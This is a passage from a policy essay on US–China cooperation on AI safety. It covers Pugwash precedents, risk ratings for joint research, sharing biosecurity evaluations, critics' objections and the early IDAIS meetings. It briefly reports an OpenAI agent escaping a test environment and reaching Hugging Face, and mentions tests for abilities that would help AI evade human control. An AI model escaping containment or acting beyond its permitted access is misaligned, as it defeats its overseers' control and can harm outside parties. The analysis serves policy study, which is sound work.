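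The evidence that this influenced Soviet leaders is weaker. The scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other decision-makers, but almost no record survives of what they said. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may still have hoped missile defence would work, in which case the scientists' warnings were probably crucial. Or their advisers may already have thought it would not work, in which case the leaders lost little by giving it up and gained an arms agreement they wanted anyway.

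She still calls the treaty a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, which is generous given roughly even odds. A historian of arms control also pointed out that a famous success is weak evidence about the usual dialogue. Rani replied that she wanted to know how good the best outcomes can be, because a few large successes may account for most of the value. That is a fair reason for a donor to gamble, but it would be a mistake to expect a large success from any particular series of meetings. The case also didn't support the common claim that dialogues produce new policy ideas, since the Americans arrived with their idea and kept arguing for it.

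Pugwash's claim to an arms control success is weaker for the 1963 treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty. It dealt with fallout, but both sides kept testing underground because Soviet leaders feared the American demand for at least eight inspections a year on Soviet territory. Better relations between scientists had not solved the problem of checking compliance.

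Contact between scientists sometimes had its influence much later and through one person. The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had attended Pugwash conferences, became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev after they travelled to Britain together in December 1984. Gorbachev's first nuclear initiative was a halt to Soviet tests in August 1985, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. A review funded by Open Philanthropy reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons.

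Open Philanthropy, later the largest known funder of the Safe AI Forum, was impressed by how little Pugwash had cost. The American Pugwash group wanted $50,000 for 1963, about $410,000 in 2019 money, and in most years managed on roughly half that. Its money troubles were partly political. Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the conferences. Pugwash dropped him, then struggled to replace his money. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to use non-partisan funding, citing Eaton as a warning.

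China's part in Pugwash is less encouraging. Evangelista and colleagues describe how the Chinese government controlled its delegation politically, although participants were supposed to attend as individuals. The American side was not wholly independent either, since some of its members kept in close touch with the White House.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

In a 2024 article, "Keep Your Enemies Safer", the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States has helped rivals make their nuclear weapons and materials safer, which is closer to technical work on AI safety. His cases, as Hatz summarises them, cover American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including attempts that failed.

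Ding found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A country needs little contact to pass on a simple idea, such as fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks (permissive action links) so that nobody can fire them without authority. People who build complex systems rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down. Explaining it takes long technical cooperation, and each side risks exposing sensitive information about its own weapons. Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* quotes Ding's conclusion that cooperation between scientists is "crucial to building the trust" they need.

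For AI, this suggests that scientists can agree fairly easily on which dangerous abilities to test for. Teaching a rival laboratory how to secure or control its most advanced model would be much harder. Ding's finding gives supporters of contact a good reason to begin early, since they cannot create the necessary trust in the middle of an emergency. It also supports the case for caution, because the most valuable help is the kind most likely to reveal secrets. Cooperation is also harder to justify for AI than for nuclear weapons, since a lock on a warhead does not make it more powerful, while knowledge about controlling an AI system may make that system more useful.

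### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The comparison works best for the people involved, because in both cases scientists with inside knowledge of a dangerous technology tried to warn governments that distrusted each other. It works less well for the technology. Hatz lists the differences researchers mention most often: AI is software, it develops very quickly, private companies lead the work, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about the risk.

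Verification is particularly difficult. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that inspectors can physically check nuclear facilities and materials, whereas the same AI models and chips serve both civilian and military purposes. Economic competition would also keep driving AI development even if the armed forces lost interest. Hatz cites more hopeful work by Mauricio Baker, who argues that inspectors could manage the problem if they concentrated on chips and if governments prepared the methods early.

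Advocates sometimes choose the nuclear comparison because it is convenient. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses it partly because AI researchers already share some intuitions about nuclear deterrence, and openly puts clarity ahead of a perfect match. Hatz defends such comparisons, arguing that they supply useful concepts, warn of past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to be much like nuclear weapons, but predicting that scientists' meetings will work again requires a similarity at least in the respects that made Pugwash effective.

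Pugwash had more time to produce results than an AI dialogue has. Eight years passed between the conversations of 1964 and the missile treaty, and frontier AI changes greatly in one. Pugwash also began in 1957, when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other. AI researchers can read one another's papers and meet at ordinary conferences, which probably makes a closed dialogue less valuable than it was then. But Xiao writes that chances for Chinese and American researchers to talk directly have become "increasingly limited", and that they need to be able to meet without fearing for their future travel. A dialogue in Singapore or Venice can add more as ordinary contact becomes harder.

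## The case for cooperation on a few selected subjects

Some people agree that the United States and China share a danger but do not want their scientists to discuss everything connected with it. They want cooperation only on subjects where it improves safety more than it helps a rival. They think these subjects can be identified in advance, and several of them have tried to sort the subjects one by one.

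A small group did most of the work of judging which subjects are safe to cooperate on. Saad Siddiqui, who works at the Safe AI Forum, helped lead both of the main papers. Oliver Guest, who had already written a guide to running safety dialogues, co-wrote the IAPS brief on what to discuss in them. Both want these dialogues to happen, so their warnings about a subject probably deserve more weight than their assurances that one is safe.

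### How cooperation could help a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of joint safety research:

- It may make AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. This makes models better behaved, and also much more useful.
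- It may help the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what an AI-run cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
- It may let someone do harm on purpose, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

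IAPS also warns that participants may reveal how advanced their side's AI is when their government would rather keep that quiet. This can happen by accident. If someone mentions that a company has begun testing for a dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its models are close to having it. A rival could use that knowledge to plan, or might race harder. The theory on racing is unsettled. In one formal model, more openness about progress makes a race more dangerous, but in a later one this happens only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. IAPS therefore considers national security the more solid reason for concern.

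### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical work against their four risks.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
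| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Such a check reveals little sensitive information if both sides agree beforehand on what it will cover. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre may see the security systems as well as the chips, and a country that helps to write the checking software could build in a way to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws.

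Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a framework for how a developer responds when a model becomes dangerous. They do best in the table because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main risk is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own industries.

Infrastructure means shared computers and software. A computing cluster bought for safety research can train any kind of model, which explains the higher ratings. Software for running tests is less sensitive, and British and Singaporean government bodies have already built some.

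It is harder to judge whether to cooperate on evaluations, which test what a model can do. To find the limits of a model's abilities, testers must learn how to get its best performance. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A rival could use other testing techniques to improve its own models. Tests in fields such as biology and cyberwarfare also contain specialist knowledge that a government may not want to share. Tests for biased or false answers mostly avoid this problem.

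Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are best suited to cooperation, though they don't advise against cooperating on the other two subjects. They rated only the risks, using their own judgement rather than a scoring rule. Finding out whether work on a subject helps safety more than it helps a rival would also require estimating the benefits, which they leave to later research.

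### Where Chinese and American concerns overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the United States and China already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most of them from 2023 or later. These included regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

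Researchers read every document in its original language and tagged 430 passages by the risk or form of regulation each covered, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University archive of AI rules. For each category, two authors separately rated the overlap as strong, moderate or weak, then resolved any disagreements through discussion.

They found strong overlap on four subjects. Both countries want users to know more about the systems they deal with and those systems to work reliably. Both also see AI as a tool for improving safety, and think that government, industry and outside experts should meet to discuss it. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and weak on privacy, legal liability and formal risk assessments.

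The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities does not reflect an important difference between the Chinese and American approaches. A Chinese state think tank tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this information as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than the internet already does. Testers who follow the Chinese approach will mostly check whether a model refuses to answer, while those who follow the American one will measure how much its answers help. The two governments could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and run quite different tests.

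The sample is also lopsided. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, while 115 of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies, so the study largely compares the Biden White House with Chinese industry. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that President Trump has since rescinded the order, and they warn that common ground doesn't make a subject worth discussing. The overlap on dangerous capabilities has probably grown on the Chinese side since 2024, given the standards body's 2026 framework on loss of control.

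Their four recommendations give different subjects to different people:

- Governments should discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep such capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups.
- Standards bodies should work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, but only for the safety of commercial products.
- Industry groups that develop labels for AI-generated content should bring in Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them.
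- Track II meetings should take up newer ideas, such as registering models or setting thresholds of computing power above which stricter rules apply. Scientists at IDAIS could discuss how to use AI to make other AI systems safer.

Evaluations come first on this list, although Bucknall and colleagues rated them as one of the harder areas. The two papers are compatible because Siddiqui and colleagues give the sensitive tests to officials, who, unlike professors at a Track II meeting, have the authority to decide what their country reveals. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) divides the work in much the same way, leaving the less sensitive subjects to unofficial talks. Officials now have a forum for the more sensitive subjects. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* reports that the two governments had turned their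 AI talks into a standing arrangement by early November 2026.

### What to discuss at unofficial meetings

The IAPS brief is the most practical of these works because it specifies what participants should leave out. Its basic rule is to avoid unpublished technical details and unpublished information about what anyone's models can do. That leaves plenty to discuss, including how to give outside auditors enough access to a model, whether a country needs one AI regulator or several, and what it would mean to comply with a red line. Participants can also discuss how to keep dangerous models out of third countries, provided they don't describe how companies protect their own models from theft.

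IAPS picks three lines of technical research that seem unlikely to make AI much more capable: how AI systems behave when they interact with each other, how to stop them from acquiring money or influence that nobody told them to seek, and how to detect when they start behaving abnormally. IAPS is more cautious about filters against misuse. Chinese law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a technique for blocking weapons advice might also improve censorship.

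The brief also separates tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of bioweapons, from tests for abilities that would help a system evade human control. It describes the second kind as safer to share, because a rival gains little from an AI system it can't control. This distinction has weakened since 2024. An agent that can get out of a test environment can also break into another company's network, as the OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face did. Armed forces would find that ability useful. IAPS foresaw part of the problem, noting that tests of whether a model can copy itself might help people build better agents for any purpose.

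On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS reaches a similar position for a different reason. She considers sweeping agreements unrealistic because the two governments trust each other so little. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, a May 2026 essay, proposes starting with "narrow, issue-specific areas" and gives four examples:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety;
- exercises, held jointly or in parallel, in which each side practises responding to an AI failure that looks like an attack;
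- talks on terminology, so that the two sides mean the same thing by the same words;
- ways to communicate about an AI incident when nobody is sure who caused it.

In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) wants experts to get used to working together, and hopes that this will slowly rebuild a minimum of trust. She doesn't discuss what either side might give away. She considers AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of biology the two most urgent dangers, but Bucknall and colleagues think joint evaluations would expose the most in those fields. The other three items on her list carry much less risk, because people can practise for a crisis or agree on definitions without giving the other side access to a model.

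### A joint test for biological misuse

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to a particular project. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to jointly test whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon. Organisations in both countries already regard this as a shared problem. In their *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026*, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for joint international efforts to assess biological risks, including those involving AI. The institutes could first share only their test method, then the questions, and finally the results.

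The method includes whom to compare (perhaps people who have the model and people who have only the internet), how to report the outcome, and which harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. Growing low-risk bacteria is one such task, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). None of this teaches anyone to make a pathogen, and little of it would improve a model, while sharing it would let each country understand the other's findings. Sharing the method therefore passes, with one exception. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. He would not allow them to explain how they prompt a model to give up sensitive data, or to share specialist biological knowledge. An existing working group, set up by NTI and Concordia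 AI, has similar limits. It will examine published approaches in general terms and won't test individual models (NTI, 2026).

The conclusion changes if the institutes share their test questions. A good question set concentrates on the problems that would stop most people from making a weapon, and the answer key contains the solutions. Even without the answers, a developer who wanted a dangerous model could use the questions to measure progress. The questions also become less useful as more people see them, because a model trained on them can score well from memory. Researchers are reluctant to release such material even within their own countries. Only two of the 107 tests in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) are public.

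Public question sets are an exception, but the institutes hardly need a joint project to use them. WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, appears in both Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), so an American company and a Chinese state laboratory have already used the same biology test. Meta keeps its tests on the most dangerous work private.

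The institutes can share overall scores for a model that anyone can download with little risk, because a rival could run the same test itself. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests DeepSeek's open models. Sharing a score for an unreleased model is riskier because a rival could use it to judge the developer's progress. Full transcripts are unsafe to share for either kind of model if they contain the dangerous answers themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who publish such studies may also break national security laws or the treaty banning biological weapons.

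Unfortunately, the results that fail could be the most valuable. If a laboratory finds that its next model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, the other country would want to know quickly, because its own laboratories may be only months behind. That warning is for governments to send, perhaps through the incident-notification channel that IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes. Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on secure testing environments that keep the questions private. These might eventually let one institute run its questions on the other's model without either seeing the other's secrets, though both would first have to trust the environment.

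### Whether the safe subjects matter

People who favour wider contact can object, with some justification, that this kind of selection removes whatever is worth discussing. Protocols got the best ratings because they contain little that is new. Siddiqui and colleagues found the strongest agreement on matters such as reliability, which companies have commercial reasons to improve anyway. IAPS itself accepts that some discussions would be more productive if participants could use unpublished findings.

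Verification is the best example of a subject whose risks look fairly low but which could matter a great deal, because neither government is likely to accept a limit on AI without some way to check that the other is obeying it. But the methods are immature. Bucknall and colleagues say that work on checking how a country uses its AI chips is only beginning.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, addressed the objection more directly in an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety, to rate twelve subjects for official talks. They scored each subject from 1 to 5 on its value and on the chance of real progress. Important subjects did well on both, including AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and the risks from non-state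 groups.

The former officials, who had negotiated with China, put only two subjects above a 50 per cent chance of success: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly everything. Thirteen people found through one diplomat's contacts are too few to settle much, and Kimmel asked about official talks rather than meetings of scientists.

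Sheehan offers another reason to hold modest talks. An official who claims to take a risk "very seriously" may be lying or being polite, but a detailed conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought about the problem and begun to build safeguards. Americans could learn this by discussing published test methods, without asking for secrets.

### Whether safety can stay separate from capability

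Opponents of cooperation doubt that anyone can share knowledge about safety without also sharing knowledge about capability. RLHF is a good example of knowledge that serves both. IAPS also mentions interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which seems to have helped researchers build models that can handle longer texts. IAPS concedes that many technical insights about safety would help a rival's AI at least somewhat.

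Sheehan replies that safety and capability don't have to be completely separate. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he argues, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, the participants can discuss testing in more general terms instead. This approach is sensible, but the percentages are only illustrative. Nobody can measure "25 per cent safer" in advance, and a small gain in capability could matter a lot if it helped with a weapon. Someone who mainly fears an accident should accept the trade-off, but someone who mainly fears that China will win the race may reject it even if the safety gain is far larger than the capability gain.

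Chinese companies did not need dialogue to learn about RLHF, because the researchers who developed it published it. Deciding what to discuss is harder when it involves leading companies' unpublished know-how. Singer therefore wants the US government to work closely with those companies on that decision, while remembering that they have their own interests.

### Who chooses the subjects

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing methods, red teaming and incident reports, limited to high-risk issues. But she insists on reciprocity, and says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US", according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models or scientific exchange. Her suspicion is understandable, because Western researchers wrote most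 of the lists of suitable subjects, partly to protect an American lead.

The criteria apply equally to both sides, so a Chinese laboratory could use the same four risks to decide what to keep from Americans. Sheehan adds that Americans have things to learn from China, because it has spent four years building a system that requires companies to register and test their models, and because future advances in safety may well come from Chinese researchers.

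Reciprocity is harder to arrange when the two sides want to discuss different things. Singer writes that at the official talks in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls on chips. He and Sheehan both reject trading chips for safety promises, and IAPS leaves open whether export controls belong on a Track II agenda.

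## The case against cooperation

Most critics object to particular effects of cooperation rather than to every meeting between American and Chinese experts. They variously argue that Beijing will use talks in bad faith, that contact makes a repressive state respectable, that talk of shared danger weakens American export controls, or that useful knowledge passes to China. Chinese sceptics complain that Americans use AI safety to hold China back.

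### Whether Beijing would bargain in good faith

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that the United States must put pressure on China before it can expect a useful agreement. He wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. He had led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. His argument has four steps:

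1. The Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models.
2. It therefore treats safety talks as a way to get American technology.
3. While it thinks it can catch up, it won't accept real limits on its AI. Nobody could verify such limits, and China would probably break them.
4. A large American lead would change this, because Beijing would then want limits on American AI and would fear the consequences of cheating.

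He concludes that Washington should close the loopholes in its export controls now and negotiate later. He estimates the American lead at eight months and thinks tighter controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four months.

His evidence for the first three steps comes from China's complaints at Geneva in 2024 about chip controls and from its history with arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing.

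The fourth step is the weakest. If Chinese strategists believe that the Soviet Union lost by making concessions to a stronger rival, a China two years behind would have more reason to refuse. Moscow agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear missiles. An American government with a two-year lead might also see no reason to limit its own companies, which China would want in return.

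Pressure also works only if the controls work. MacCarthy thinks they merely speed up China's push to make its own chips (*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, 2026). Some evidence supports this. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies in 2026, but none had arrived by late May, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. The centre attributes the delay partly to Chinese suspicion of the terms, which included testing the chips in the United States. But McGuire points out that Chinese companies have repeatedly called the controls their biggest constraint, so the controls evidently have some effect.

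McGuire still accepts a dialogue if it covers only safety and leaves out export controls. He thinks it could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations. A meeting of scientists on published test methods would fit within those limits, so his position is closer to that of people who favour cooperation on selected subjects than to that of people who want no contact.

Talks may also be useful even without good faith. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each government to learn enough about the other's fears, and how it is responding to them, to keep suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials make the more self-interested argument that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

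The Washington summit of September 2026 fits McGuire's prediction fairly well. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Since both governments refused limits, China's refusal is poor evidence of bad faith.

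### Whether contact makes a repressive state respectable

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, say that Beijing's work on AI governance improves its reputation abroad even where that work is mostly "performative". They are writing about diplomacy and technical standards, but the point also applies to scientists. Well-known foreign scientists lend prestige to the institutions they meet, several of which belong to a state that censors and surveils its citizens. A better reputation makes it easier for that state to spread its rules and products, so the scientists end up helping it do so.

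Chinese AI safety rules include political censorship. One standard calls for developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, which in practice includes facts the Communist Party finds inconvenient. A government think tank's AI safety benchmark includes a category covering "sensitive politics". A foreign scientist who praises Chinese progress on "AI safety" could therefore be praising censorship without knowing it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly warns Westerners against assuming that China shares their concerns.

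The objection holds only if dialogues give Chinese institutions prestige they could not easily get elsewhere, which seems doubtful for most dialogues. Wong and Fedasiuk count more than $22 billion of Chinese investment and contracts in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017, and 505 Chinese proposals to two international standards bodies in 2025. A professor's signature on a joint statement adds little to that. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves propose that the United States take a bigger part in international AI governance, because staying away leaves China to write the rules.

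The objection is stronger against some partners and events than others. A public ceremony in Shanghai is better publicity than a closed meeting in Singapore. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) focuses on institutions that build surveillance tools, and organisers can avoid these. Neither of the two laboratories it names is among the main partners in the safety dialogues.

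### Whether talk of shared danger weakens export controls

People who believe AI endangers both countries will want them to cooperate. Beijing will ask for chips in return, and Americans who want the talks to succeed will be tempted to agree. Some critics also expect Americans to slow down out of fear of AI while China carries on.

There are signs of the first danger. The Fudan centre calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. MacCarthy favours both a safety dialogue and looser controls, although he wants to loosen the controls because he thinks they don't work.

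Contact would cause the feared one-sided slowdown only if it changed American policy more than Chinese policy, which could happen. Western scientists who fear advanced AI can campaign openly at home, but Lee judges that the Chinese experts who study such risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. A meeting that alarmed both delegations equally might therefore restrain only the United States.

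So far, though, concern about AI's dangers has not come with support for looser chip controls. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the leading laboratories to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them. Beijing attacked the essay, which would be odd if it were using talk of safety to slow the United States. In November, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, MacCarthy expected Washington to tighten its chip controls and the safety talks to go ahead anyway. Controls and talks can evidently coexist, and McGuire and Thorbecke, who agree on little else, both want them kept separate.

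### Whether contact passes on useful knowledge

Much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful, and Chinese participants may share what they learn with a company or ministry at home. If a meeting improves China's capabilities more than it improves everyone's safety, Americans who fear a Chinese lead should not take part.

This requires participants to reveal something unpublished that outsiders can't learn from the models themselves. Chinese companies have other ways to learn. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) records that three American security agencies accused them in September 2026 of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access its Claude models, and Alibaba had not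 responded by the end of August, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Discussing published test methods seems harmless by comparison.

Sceptics can fairly answer that leaks through one channel don't excuse leaks through another. A company can block suspicious accounts, but it can't take back what a researcher has revealed in conversation. That is a good reason to take the precautions that Guest and colleagues suggest, but a weaker reason to cancel a meeting of professors and former diplomats.

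### Chinese suspicion of American safety talk

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who insists on reciprocity, is sceptical of cooperation and sets conditions for it. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), she says China can't accept one country's test results as an international standard. She also wouldn't allow intrusive audits of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training data or core engineering.

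Her worry about "AI security" as an excuse has a precedent in U.S. technology policy. In a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she recalls that the Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies, but then extended the controls to chips, equipment, software and memory one after another. She doesn't want "AI security" to expand in the same way. Zhang Linghan, a specialist in AI law in Beijing, says in East View Press' *AI for Good* that abuse of the concept of security has already severely damaged trust in technology cooperation.

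Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, goes much further. The account often signals official thinking. On 30 August 2026 it described the "control" that Washington proposes for AI as an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", Bloomberg reported. It also said that before any "substantive" talks, the United States must prove that its own companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Chinese officials also worried that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos model as a weapon against China, and asked why the company denied China access to it for normal purposes.

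Amodei's September essay made the suspicion worse. *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" really meant "to attempt to curb China's AI development" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

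The serious argument behind the rhetoric is that safety rules would protect the American lead even if the danger is real. On this view, the Americans who warn most loudly about AI also want China to stay behind, and they would write the tests. The companies already in front can most easily afford to pass those tests. Liu Dian of Fudan University makes the point about cost in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), arguing that compulsory tests and outside audits would slow competitors more than the leaders.

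Yao Xu and Guo Borui develop this in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They examine an earlier essay by Amodei, from June, which proposes mandatory testing of models above a computing-power threshold. Anthropic already pays for much of this testing, while smaller companies, universities and open-source developers would face a heavy new cost. They also note that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, and argue that a rule meant to protect humanity would also apply outside the United States.

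The critics are partly right about Amodei. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", so keeping China behind was an open aim of the September essay. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. He also proposed limits on China's pace of development similar to those he wanted for American companies. The critics' wider conclusion holds only if every safety measure favours whoever is ahead, and some plainly don't. A channel for reporting incidents burdens both sides about equally, and the Chinese government accepted one.

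China also entered talks without the US AI legislation that Yuyuan Tantian had demanded as a condition. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments had agreed by 21 September to continue their talks. The United States still had no AI legislation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. The condition was probably a bargaining position, at least in part.

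It is hard to know how many Chinese scientists share these suspicions, because *Global Times* is state-backed, chooses whom to quote, and quoted mostly analysts of trade, technology policy and security. Many in the wider public find warnings of an AI catastrophe remote and distinctly Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). But Chinese technology media have received Western essays on AI risk well, partly because editors and translators softened them. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources it examined mentioned US–China competition, although it was a central theme of all four essays they covered. One translation changed "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, to "large state entities", so its readers saw the warning about AI without the part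 that presents their government as the danger.

### The facts in dispute

The three camps disagree about three matters that evidence could help to settle:

- **Whether dialogues change decisions.** Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen unofficial talks since 2023, by Thorbecke's count. The case for wide contact depends on at least a few such meetings changing what a government or company does. McGuire expects no change in Beijing's position while it thinks it can catch up.
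- **Whether joint work leaks capability.** Opponents doubt that anyone can pick out safe subjects in advance, while supporters of wide contact think most of what matters is already public.
- **Whether Chinese partners carry weight at home.** If they have none, contact can inform Americans but can't restrain China. If they have a lot, meetings with them are worth more, and so is anything they learn there that could help the Chinese state.

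## Whether dialogues and conferences have influenced governments

Chinese and Western experts have held regular private meetings about AI since 2019, and governments have since done several things the experts recommended. There is little evidence that governments did them because of the meetings, but such evidence would be hard to find because participants keep most of what they say confidential.

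### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao convened it with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. Nineteen people signed the statement, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. Four of them, including Zeng Yi and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, worked at institutions in mainland China.

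The signatories wrote, in both English and Chinese, that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to:

- register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open models;
- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- make developers of frontier models accept independent audits;
- set red lines, and immediately shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies.

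They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The scientists' statement came out on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration on AI risks. But Britain had invited China before the scientists met, so their statement can't be why China attended.

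The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the best-known IDAIS statement. BAAI was the Chinese partner, and Geoffrey Hinton joined Bengio and Yao. The participants wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can:

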